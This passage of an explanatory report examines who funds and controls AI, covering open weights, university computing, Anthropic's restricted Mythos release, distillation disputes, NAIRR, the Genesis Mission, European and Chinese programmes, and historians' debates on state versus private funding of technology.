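|---|---|---|
| Free chat | Ask questions, within limits | Change the limits or the model at any time |
| Paid interface | Build products that send requests to the model | Raise prices, ban uses or close an account |
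| Downloadable weights | Run, study and adapt the model | Set licence terms, but not recall copies |
| Weights with training data and code | Check how the developer made the model, and make it again | Very little |

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is one of the few developers that also publish their data and code. Some licences restrict who can use a model. Meta's licence for its Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, a condition that applied to its largest rivals and very few other companies.

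Models with free weights still cost money to run. At one byte for each of its 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least nine of them, which would cost about $270,000 at Huxiu's price for a top chip. Most users rent the computing instead, so they still depend on the cloud companies.

### The universities

The cost of computing has affected universities most. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of new AI doctorates from American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

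The gap has persisted. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a Stanford University count in which industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. This count covers a wider set of models than the 96 per cent figure, so the difference between them does not show a decline. An earlier study by Ahmed and Wahed of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences found that large companies and elite universities gained from the rise of neural networks, while lower-ranked universities lost ground.

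Universities can do useful research on AI without training the largest models. Open weights let a laboratory examine a model that somebody else paid to train, and Hinton's group trained the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest on two gaming graphics cards. But academics cannot easily check a company's claims about a closed model, and those who rely on free cloud credits depend on firms they may want to criticise. For these reasons, governments have begun to offer researchers computing time.

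### Who may use Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It said the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones that release would be dangerous. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

The reasoning is sound if defenders can use a head start to repair flaws before attackers exploit them. But the company chose the defenders. An organisation outside the programme might have the same flaws and no such tool, while competitors inside got an advantage they could not buy elsewhere. Outsiders also could not verify much of the danger themselves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months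 ahead of the earlier trend, but less clear evidence that the model was much better in practice at finding them.

If the trend held, other developers would catch up by around the end of the year, so Anthropic could only delay the spread of the ability. Before then, on 9 June, it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so customers who paid for the stronger one did not always get it, and Anthropic decided when they did.

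### Copying by distillation

A company that sells only its model's answers still reveals information that competitors can use, as Arrow's argument about information implies. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A competitor can do this without seeing the stronger model's weights, and saves itself much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

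On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Anthropic had said in February that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July.

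Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is not in itself illegal. American copyright law does not protect text without a human author, and OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the answers they receive. Companies that object to distillation rely instead on contract terms that forbid using their models' answers to build a competing model. These terms are hard to enforce against a foreign firm using other people's accounts. The companies' complaint is awkward because they trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

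Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an American official who called the copying of American models the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If the official is right, stopping the copying would protect the leaders' profits and their reason to invest, but would also weaken the open-weight models that hold down prices. If the others are right, stricter checks on customers would do little besides inconvenience honest users. Restricting a model to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, also makes it harder to distil, so a company can have both safety and commercial reasons for doing it.

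The American armed services could insist on a second supplier for chips in the 1960s because they were the main customers. No buyer of AI models has that kind of influence over the developers, so the developers mostly set the terms on which others may build on their work.

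## Governments as funders of AI since 2020

Governments still pay for much of the research, data and training that AI companies draw on. The National Science Foundation alone spends about $700 million a year on AI researchers and their equipment, according to a briefing by AAU (2026), an association of American research universities. The five hyperscalers are forecast to spend that much about every eight hours in 2026.

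Haddad's *Funding the future* quotes Jenn Gustetic, a former NASA research manager, who says that investors will bet on a product or a business model but are much less willing to pay to find out whether something is technically possible. AI companies are partly an exception, since investors gave them billions before anybody knew how far larger models would improve. Her rule holds better for data, which few investors would wait decades to collect. Researchers took more than fifty years to work out the shapes of about 200,000 proteins for the Protein Data Bank, which began with government support in 1971. Google DeepMind then used that data to train a model that helped to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins in about a year.

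### Computing time for universities

In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on computers they could not afford, much as the NSF's supercomputer centres and NSFNET did in the 1980s. Researchers and teachers at American universities, non-profits and government bodies may apply, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. Start-ups and small businesses need a federal grant to qualify. Projects last a year. By September 2026 the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators.

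The task force that designed NAIRR had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot ran on far less. In 2025 UIDP, a network of universities and companies, put the foundation's investment at $30 million and the companies' contributions in kind at $80 million a year. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the foundation made the programme permanent by awarding $35 million over five years for an operations centre. The award is a cooperative agreement, like the one that paid for the NSFNET network, but it pays for a website, training and support. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the centre may not use the money to acquire infrastructure. A separate $100 million programme will set up state and regional centres.

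CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the computing power of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in 2024 was equal to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta was then planning to own 350,000. Nearly nine-tenths of the pilot's total came from Summit, an old supercomputer that was due to close that October and that NAIRR projects could use only part of the time. The computing time the pilot had allocated would have been enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. Companies including Voltage Park, a cloud firm, have since added more. Voltage Park gave a million hours on H100s, about what 114 chips provide in a year of continuous use.

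### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories and has long operated some of the world's fastest supercomputers. In November 2025 President Trump ordered it to start the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department is building a shared platform of data, AI models, computers and robotic laboratories, and pays teams to use AI on problems such as designing reactors or predicting water supplies.

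The sums have grown quickly. The department awarded $320 million in December 2025. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported commitments from more than fifteen agencies, and by October the portfolio had 297 projects. The $5 billion is a poor guide to government spending so far, however, because it includes over $1.3 billion that the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, expects to commit in fiscal 2027, according to GovConWire.

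Some of the money is also not new. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that most of the early funding came from the department's regular budget. The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the computers, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) says would come from money already set aside for hydrogen projects. The House had signalled that it would refuse. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes accounts that his office is diverting research funds to it. IFP's figures support at least part of those accounts.

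IFP objected that the Genesis Mission had too many aims. The president's order compared it to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, while the department had listed 26 goals. IFP advised choosing a handful. The White House's July announcement listed 18, from childhood cancer to nuclear weapons parts. Apollo's managers could settle arguments about money by asking what would get astronauts to the Moon sooner, but Genesis has no such test.

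### Europe's AI factories and a Swiss model

The European Union and its member states share the cost of "AI factories", which combine a public supercomputer with staff who help researchers and small companies use it. They had chosen 19 by October 2025. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost €500 million, half from the EU and half from German governments. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and expects private investors to pay most of the cost.

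European governments have paid for many small language models, partly because commercial ones were poor at languages such as Swedish and Finnish. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, admit that this divided public computing among so many projects that none could build a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers. The 200-megawatt campus whose cost Van Nieuwerburgh estimated, with about 84,000 chips, could supply that many hours in five days.

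Switzerland, which is outside the EU, concentrated its effort on one model family. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, excluding websites whose owners had objected to AI training. They published the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the training data.

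The larger version of Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours to train on a public supercomputer. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price its final training run, that would cost about $12 million, more than twice DeepSeek's figure for a stronger model with a more efficient design. On tests of general knowledge, Apertus roughly matched Meta's Llama model of the same size, which was more than a year old, and scored well below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before. So a small country can afford a fully open model about a year behind Meta's open-weight ones, but probably not one that companies would choose for demanding work.

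### Public machines and a private one

The table compares systems by the maximum speed of their AI chips in exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations a second, at the precision common in AI training. The first figure comes from CSET. The others are the number of chips multiplied by Nvidia's rated speed per chip.

| System | AI chips | Exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, 2024 | Several kinds | 3.8 |
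| Horizon, University of Texas, 2026 | 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells | 10 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | 24 |
| Colossus 1, SpaceX, 2026 | More than 220,000 Nvidia chips | About 220, if all were H100s |
| Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory, planned | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells | 250 |

Horizon is the National Science Foundation's flagship supercomputer and, according to UT Austin (2025), the largest academic supercomputer in the United States. One private data centre has about 22 times its capacity. Horizon must also serve researchers in every science, including those who simulate galaxies and earthquakes.

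The foundation did not pay noticeably more than a company would have. It is investing over $400 million, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), or about $40 million an exaflop, compared with about $39 million for Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. The comparison is rough because the foundation's money also pays for ordinary processors and scientific software, but it suggests that the gap comes from the size of the budget, not waste.

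Public programmes buy from the same few suppliers as everybody else. Dell and Nvidia helped to develop Horizon. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will use Nvidia's chips to build two machines for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026). Governments that expand public computing therefore add to Nvidia's sales, and probably pay its profit margin.

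The Energy Department is building Solstice, the only public machine in the table on the scale of Colossus 1, in partnership with Oracle and Nvidia, and a third machine, Lux, with AMD. Reuters reported in October 2025 that AMD and its partners would supply the Lux hardware and the capital, the department would house it, and both sides would share the computing power. Companies have also promised the Genesis Mission more than $800 million in support, including computing credits and access to models, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Credits let a laboratory start quickly, but they run out, and by then its researchers may have built their work around one company's tools.

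### Subsidies, shares and tax relief

Much larger public sums reach AI indirectly, through the companies that make chips and run data centres. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. The Commerce Department awarded $6.6 billion of this to TSMC, Nvidia's main manufacturer. The act also gave companies a tax credit worth 25 per cent of their investment, and Congress raised the rate to 35 per cent in 2025.

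In August 2025 the government went further and took about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants it had already awarded Intel but not yet handed over, so taxpayers got shares for money they would otherwise have given away. But the government now owns part of a company whose competitors it also subsidises, regulates and buys from. NASA did not ask for shares when it helped to finance SpaceX.

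Tax relief costs more than most research programmes and attracts less notice. Most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislature's auditors estimated that the exemption cost $928 million in fiscal 2023. Virginia's basic sales tax rate of 5.3 per cent would come to about $300 million on the $5.6 billion of equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus.

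Since 2025 federal law has also let companies deduct the whole cost of equipment in the first year. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, the campus's owner saves $1.18 billion at once, instead of about $235 million a year for five years. The total is the same, but getting it early is worth about $160 million at a discount rate of 8 per cent. Together the two reliefs are worth about $460 million, thirteen times the five-year award for NAIRR's operations centre. Companies would have built some of these campuses anyway. Kealey objects to public research money on the same grounds, and the objection is stronger here because the recipients are among the richest companies in the world.

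Military orders have been small by comparison. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic earned about that much a day in the third quarter of 2026. The federal government has also offered companies land, including sites at Oak Ridge and the Idaho National Laboratory, to build data centres next to new power plants.

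### China's mixture

China's central government mostly invests through funds that buy shares. The third and largest phase of its national chip fund, which opened in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). In January 2025 that fund helped set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI. Funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also bought shares in the model developer Zhipu in 2025.

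Local governments also pay part of companies' bills. In 2025 Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in vouchers that firms could spend on renting computers. In November of that year the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips need 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount mainly offset the cost of the extra electricity.

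Private companies still build most of China's leading AI models. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI over three years, more than the third phase of the national chip fund. Estimates of the split between public and private money are uncertain. Bank of America's analysts expected Chinese capital spending on AI to reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan in 2025, with about 400 billion from the government. That would be around 60 per cent, a far higher share than in the United States.

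Not all of this public money was well spent. MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese news reports, wrote in March 2025 that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing capacity was idle. Local officials had wanted data centres to bring growth, and many of the builders had little experience of AI. Some had put their centres where electricity was cheap but too far from users to respond quickly. The companies that laid fibre in the 1990s also built too much capacity, but with private money.

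### The proposal for public AI

Tan and his colleagues want governments to go beyond grants of computing time and provide "public AI", meaning publicly financed models and computers that anyone can use, run by institutions that answer to the public. Several of them belong to organisations that promote the idea. An open-weight model still needs chips, engineers and constant upkeep to run, and they compare it to a library whose books are free but so numerous that readers have to hire a guide. They therefore argue that public money should pay for answering users' questions and improving a model after release, as well as for training it.

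*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), reached a similar view and recommended a plan for public-interest access to computing. An international alliance certifies software and data as digital public goods, but had not yet certified any AI system. A non-profit, the Public AI Inference Utility, provides a small version of public AI by letting people use Apertus free of charge, although it relies on donated computers.

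Tan and his colleagues argue that companies can withdraw free AI services, as Alibaba did in April 2026 when it ended free access to its coding tool. They are answering the view, held by many people, that the market already makes AI available to the public because anyone can use a good chatbot for free. Their argument is fair for services but weaker for model weights that people have already downloaded.

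Critics also expect governments to be slow, wasteful and open to capture by the companies they pay. Tan and his colleagues accept this concern as valid, but point to GPS and the internet, and suggest that universities and non-profits could run the systems. Their examples are selective. The Strategic Computing Initiative and Minitel were also public projects, and GPS had no commercial rival improving every few months. They make a better, more modest argument that governments already buy a great deal of AI and could attach conditions about openness to that spending.

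Public budgets may also be too small to keep pace. Tan and his colleagues respond to this concern by citing LAION, a non-profit that used public supercomputers in Europe to train models linking pictures or sounds to text. Its sound model had 14 million downloads a month in January 2026, more than twice as many as the popular small version of Llama. But these models are much smaller than a frontier language model. A public developer could save money by staying a year behind, as Apertus did. The largest models need far more computing each year, though, so a programme with a fixed budget would soon fall further behind.

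The remaining objection is that governments should write rules instead of building things. Tan and his colleagues answer that regulation can stop harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee access. American telephone regulation is a counterexample, because the Federal Communications Commission enabled thousands of internet providers without laying any cable. A similar rule could make AI developers let outside researchers test their closed models, at little public cost, but it could not give a university the chips to train its own model.

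## What historians say about funding, competition and access

Historians and economists have interpreted these histories in five main ways. They disagree about how much the source of the money mattered, and all of them have trouble showing what would have happened if somebody else had paid. The table lists the main cases. Its last column describes the market roughly ten years after the date in the first column.

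| Case | Payer | Instrument | Owner of the result | Openness | Competition ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP, 1983 | US Defense Department | Research contracts | Nobody | Free to read, use and change | Several commercial carriers, many equipment makers |
| Minitel, early 1980s | French state | State investment | The state | Approved services only | Many services, one network |
| NSFNET, 1987 | National Science Foundation, Michigan, IBM, MCI | Cooperative agreement | The private partners | Research and education traffic only | Thousands of access providers, a few large backbones |
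| .com names, 1993 | The foundation, then customers | Cooperative agreement | Network Solutions | Anyone could buy a name | Many sellers, one registry |
| Long-distance fibre, 1996 | Investors and lenders | Shares and debt | Private carriers | Capacity for sale | Fewer carriers, after bankruptcies and mergers |
| Apollo, 1961 | NASA | Cost-plus contracts | The government | Know-how mostly stayed with contractors | No other buyer for the rockets, but competing chip makers |
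| Comsat, 1962 | Shareholders, with NASA research | Equity | Comsat, then Intelsat | Sold through other carriers | One international system, domestic market opening |
| GPS, 1995 | US Defense Department | Procurement | The government | Free, but degraded until 2000 | One American system, competing receiver makers |
| Landsat under EOSAT, 1985 | US government | Operating contract | The government, with EOSAT selling images | High prices, copying restricted | The government taking the programme back |
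| Space station cargo, 2006 | NASA, SpaceX, Orbital | Milestone payments, then fixed-price orders | The companies | Services for sale, designs private | Two suppliers |
| Neural networks, 1985 | US Navy, National Science Foundation, foundations, AT&T | Grants, contracts, company research | Mostly nobody | Published, with an AT&T patent | A few commercial uses |
| Frontier models, 2015 | Investors and cloud companies | Equity, profits and debt | The developers | Mostly paid answers, some open weights | About as concentrated as five equal firms |

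### The state as investor

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2011), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argued that governments have done much more than fill gaps left by private firms. In her account, public agencies chose new fields before businesses saw their potential, paid for the most uncertain research and sometimes oversaw its commercial development. She wrote that none of the revolutions in computing, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology "would have occurred without the leading role of the state".

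She also objects to how the rewards were divided. A National Science Foundation grant paid for the work behind Google's search algorithm, but the foundation got no share of Google's profits. Economists usually reply that the state collects its return through tax. In an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, she answers that many of these companies pay little tax and move jobs abroad. She suggests that governments keep shares or some of the patent rights, or make loans whose repayments depend on the borrower's income.

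The sociologist Fred Block argued in *Swimming Against the Current* (2008) that the US federal government had greatly expanded its help for companies bringing new technology to market over the previous thirty years, and that few people noticed because free-market ideas dominated public debate. In *Revisiting the Hidden Developmental State* (2024), Block, Keller and Negoita found that these programmes had grown since, and that most voters still did not know about them.

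The National Research Council's 1999 study of computing reported that more than half of the papers cited in computing patent applications acknowledged government funding, and that companies such as Sun, Silicon Graphics and Digital grew out of federally funded work. But it described federal research as only one element in their success, since the companies also spent heavily on development, factories and marketing.

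Mazzucato's account fits GPS and the internet's protocols well, but it overstates the success of DARPA's speech recognition work. In *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, Mazzucato (2026) says that the 1970s programme led to near-human recognition of a 1,000-word vocabulary. In fact, its best system was far too slow to be useful, and DARPA ended the programme.

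Her example of a lost reward is the electric-car maker Tesla. In 2009 the Energy Department backed loans of $465 million to Tesla and $500 million to Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that went bankrupt two years later. The government was to receive three million Tesla shares only if Tesla failed. She would have given the government the shares if Tesla succeeded. At $167 each, they would have covered a $500 million loss, and Tesla's share price passed that level in 2013.

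Nesta, a British innovation foundation, replied that counting who shares a company's profits leaves out what its customers gain from better products. That gain can be the larger part of the return, as it was with GPS, and charging for a technology can destroy that gain. A royalty on TCP/IP would have deterred the users who made the protocols valuable. Public shareholdings do not deter users in this way, so the argument for them is stronger in a case like SpaceX, though a shareholding would have made NASA part-owner of one of the two companies competing for its cargo orders.

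### Would companies have done it anyway?

Alberto Mingardi, who runs a free-market institute in Milan, thinks Mazzucato credits governments with results they never aimed at. In *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015), he points out that public spending in Western democracies rose from about 10 per cent of national output to more than 40 per cent during the twentieth century. With so much money, governments were bound to pay for some useful inventions. Britain industrialised in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries while its government spent mostly on defence and old war debts, and private investors paid for the first railways.

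Mingardi also argues that anyone claiming governments can pick winners has to show that they did so on purpose. Nobody at ARPA planned a commercial internet. An article on Oxford University Press's blog, which otherwise gives the government much of the credit, calls commercial use an unintended consequence. Mingardi quotes the economic historian Price Fishback, who thought the military's role was sufficient to develop the early technology "but arguably it was not necessary".

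Mingardi and the economist Deirdre McCloskey extended the argument in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). The book's publisher, the American Institute for Economic Research, went as far as saying in a favourable review that states mostly obstruct entrepreneurs by favouring established businesses. Governments did favour an existing contractor for the .com names and Landsat. But the American armed services bought chips from new companies while larger private customers were still hesitating.

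Parts of this criticism rest on weak history. Mingardi credits packet switching to J. C. R. Licklider and Leonard Kleinrock at MIT. Mowery and Simcoe, in *Is the Internet a U.S. Invention?*, name Kleinrock, Paul Baran and Donald Davies. Baran was working for the US Air Force and Davies for a British government laboratory, so correcting the list gives public money a larger role. In the Wall Street Journal, Gordon Crovitz credited much of the internet to research at the copier company Xerox. Scientific American's *Yes, Government Researchers Really Did Invent the Internet* replied that Crovitz had misunderstood the technology. Xerox developed Ethernet, which connects the machines on a single network, whereas the internet uses TCP/IP to join separate networks.

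In an IMF profile of Mazzucato (2020), another critic, the economist Arthur Diamond, says that officials are too far from the technical problems to follow hunches as entrepreneurs do. This is a fair description of the European officials who backed OSI, but it fits ARPA poorly because most of its managers were researchers themselves.

The view that companies would have acted anyway is strongest for communications satellites, where AT&T had a design, customers and money before NASA chose a design. It also holds for the invention of the chip, which Texas Instruments funded with its own money. It is much weaker for neural networks, which few companies backed until the method worked.

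Neither side can rerun the events to test its claim. The National Research Council admits that history "cannot suggest what directions might have been taken without federal support". This limits both Mazzucato's claim that the state was necessary and any claim that the market would have been enough.

### Evidence from sudden changes in public money

Economists try to get around this problem by studying periods when public research money rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the prospects of the places or industries receiving it. The Second World War was the largest such case. Between 1940 and 1945 a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) calculate that at the height of the war the government funded the research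 behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent years.

Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county. They measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD contracts and followed the clusters from 1930 to 1970. Heavily funded clusters and the others had grown at similar rates before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, electronics patents in 1960 were ten times their pre-war level.

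Long after the OSRD had closed, new firms started in these clusters and others moved in, apparently because skilled people and suppliers were already there. The companies and inventors who had held OSRD contracts did not account for the later growth, and neither did continued government spending in the same places. This growth is hard to reconcile with Kealey's view that public money only displaces private research.

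Some of the extra patents could still have come at the expense of other counties. To check, Gross and Sampat compared American patenting with British and French patenting in the same fields. In the most heavily funded fields, patenting grew over 50 per cent more in the United States. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole country, but if war damage fell hardest on European electronics firms, the gap would still overstate the effect of the funding.

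Many of the contracts let the contractor keep the patents, and much of the money went to elite universities and large companies. Senator Harley Kilgore warned at the time that this would concentrate research in a few places and fields. Gross and Sampat conclude that he "was right to be concerned", but they cannot say whether spreading the money more widely would have produced as much. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, they warn against generalising from wartime to other settings.

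In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens study the whole country over a longer period. They examined every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five large federal agencies and kept those that seemed unrelated to the state of the economy. Increases in nondefence research raised business productivity, mostly eight to fifteen years later. They estimate a return of 140 to 210 per cent and attribute about a fifth of postwar growth in business productivity to government research.

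Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1 per cent increase in nondefence research capital, the accumulated value of past research, raises business output by about 0.06 per cent. That capital averaged 3.9 per cent of national output, so increasing it by 1 per cent costs about 0.039 per cent of output. Dividing the gain by the cost gives a return of roughly 150 per cent. The return is very high despite the modest effect on productivity because the government spends so little on research.

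Private research spending rose after these budget increases as well. The rise was small for nondefence research, but Kealey's argument predicts a fall.

Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a single, high return for all nondefence research, and NASA accounted for most of the extra nondefence dollars. This seems to conflict with Kantor and Whalley's finding that Moon contracts did little for productivity in the counties that won them. Both results can be right if the gains spread across the country. It is also possible that the return on Apollo was poor and a better return on medical research raised the average.

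### The rules around the money

David Mowery and Timothy Simcoe doubt that public money alone explains the American lead in the internet, because Britain and France also paid for early networks. In Britain, Donald Davies proposed a national network in 1965, but officials in Harold Wilson's government wanted new civilian industries quickly, and he could not promise early commercial uses. His network never grew beyond a single site. ARPA had more money and did not need as much certainty before funding a project.

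Mowery and Simcoe give at least as much weight to the antitrust settlements with AT&T, the Federal Communications Commission's rules and flat charges for local calls as to federal funding. American companies had also bought many computers. By 1999 they were investing $542 billion a year in information technology, more than 500 times what the federal government had spent on computer science research in 1995.

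The international evidence partly supports them. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States were the only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without per-minute charges for local calls, and all four had high rates of internet use. But some Nordic countries had overtaken the United States by the late 1990s. Finland, one of the leaders, had several dozen telephone companies for much of the twentieth century, so it fits an explanation based on competition better than one based on American rules.

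Several pairs of cases had the same funder and different outcomes:

- France paid for both CYCLADES and Minitel. It ended the open design and kept the closed one.
- The US government paid for TCP/IP and tried to require OSI. Working software, given away, beat a purchasing rule.
- The National Science Foundation used cooperative agreements for NSFNET and for domain names. Thousands of firms came to sell internet access, while one company kept the .com registry.
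- NASA owned Apollo's spacecraft and let SpaceX own Dragon, which left SpaceX free to sell to other customers.
- The government paid for Landsat throughout, but far fewer people used its images under EOSAT's prices than when they were free.

The terms also produced openness without public money. AT&T developed Unix at its own expense, and universities got it cheaply because of a court settlement. This is good evidence that the terms matter independently of who provides the money.

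Funding and access are connected because a public agency doesn't need sales and can therefore require publication, whereas an investor who required it would usually lose money. Mowery and Simcoe's explanation is hard to refute because it lists so many causes that any country that did badly will have lacked one of them. Greenstein thinks luck belongs on the list too.

Langlois (2015), in *The Internet as Collective Invention*, draws a more free-market conclusion from similar evidence. He describes the government's influences as "varied and uncoordinated" and the internet's development as a largely spontaneous process in which many people improved a shared design. Mowery and Simcoe agree that no agency coordinated the work. They think the overlap between agencies was useful because nobody knew which approach would succeed, but this overlap depended on several agencies having money to spend.

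### What speculators leave behind

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economic historian Carlota Perez treats speculation as a regular part of technological change. In her account, investors rush into a new technology and build too much. After a crash, governments write new rules, and the rest of the economy then puts the technology to use over a longer period. The venture capitalist and economist William Janeway adds an earlier role for the state in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012), arguing that governments pay for the research and speculators then pay to build at a scale that careful investors would refuse to fund.

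In the second half of the 1990s, venture capitalists behaved much as Janeway describes. Mowery and Simcoe report 657 venture capital investments worth $3.3 billion in American information technology companies in 1995, and more than 1,600 worth over $20 billion in 1999. The average investment rose from about $5 million to $12.5 million. Venture capitalists were too optimistic, but they also financed some important new products. Carriers that overbuilt their networks helped make long-distance capacity cheap, mostly at the expense of shareholders and lenders.

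People remember the booms that left railways and cables behind, and this makes speculation look more useful than it is. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch tried to avoid that error by studying 58 technologies, including ones that never had a bubble. They found that bubbles were most likely when nobody knew how a technology would make money, investors could buy shares in companies focused on it, inexperienced people were buying, and there was an appealing story. Many useful technologies spread without a bubble. A bubble may still speed up construction, but some of what gets built is wasted, like the fibre that nobody used.

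Private investors have nevertheless spent far more on building than the public programmes did. The next table shows each sum as a share of American output over the same years.

| Programme | Money counted | Spending per $1 million of US output |
|---|---|---|
| NSFNET backbone, 1987–1995 | $57.9 million from the National Science Foundation | About $1.20 |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $25.8 billion | About $2,100 |
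| Five hyperscalers' capital expenditure, 2025 | $381 billion | About $12,000 |
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 (projected) | $10.3 trillion | About $36,000 |

The figures do not cover quite the same things, because the hyperscalers' total includes buildings abroad and Amazon's warehouses, while the NSFNET figure covers only the backbone. Adding the estimated $2.2 billion that all public sources spent on academic networking would raise the NSFNET figure to about $50 per $1 million of output. Even so, as a share of output, the hyperscalers spent nearly six times as much in one year as Apollo did in an average year. NASA's entire budget peaked in 1966 at about $7,000 per $1 million of output.

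These sums are a poor measure of the value of what they bought. The foundation influenced the internet by choosing TCP/IP early, when a few million dollars was enough to determine what thousands of networks would use. Speculative investors put in much more money later, but by then the protocols were settled and no investor could own them.

### What the military paid for

Historians of the Cold War ask what researchers might have worked on without military funding. In "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), Paul Forman argued that this funding drew American physicists from fundamental questions towards devices and techniques the armed services wanted. Stuart Leslie traced its effect on laboratories and teaching at MIT and Stanford in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993). Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996) linked early computing to the ambition to watch and control a worldwide conflict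 from a central command post.

The historian Daniel Kevles objected that Forman assumed researchers would otherwise have done some purer physics, which nobody can describe. Physicists had also helped decide what the military paid for. Forman's supporters can answer that individual decisions are easier to trace than the direction of a whole science. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, for example, organised AI research around three military applications.

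Military funding had a less consistent effect on who could see the results. In 1945 the US Army's ballistics laboratory proposed to declassify the design of ENIAC, its pioneering computer, as soon as the machine worked. The Navy held seminars on programming in the 1950s, when the field had no journals of its own. Mowery and Simcoe contrast this openness with Britain, where military and civilian computer researchers knew too little of each other's work. ARPA published its protocols but kept most outsiders off its network. The Defense Department let everyone use GPS but made the civilian signal less accurate.

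Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that increases in defence research raised productivity within fifteen years. Secrecy may be one reason, and another is that defence money goes more to developing particular products than to basic research. The benefits may also take longer to appear. The OSRD's research was also military, but its work on radar, penicillin and electronics had wide civilian uses after the war.

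### AI since 2025

Military money has much less influence on today's AI. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that investors back companies with ordinary commercial products, which the Defense Department later adapts, and that few companies use private money to develop technology specifically for the military. Forman asked who chooses the problems, and in AI it is now mainly the companies. They also decide who sees the results, as Anthropic did when it chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview.

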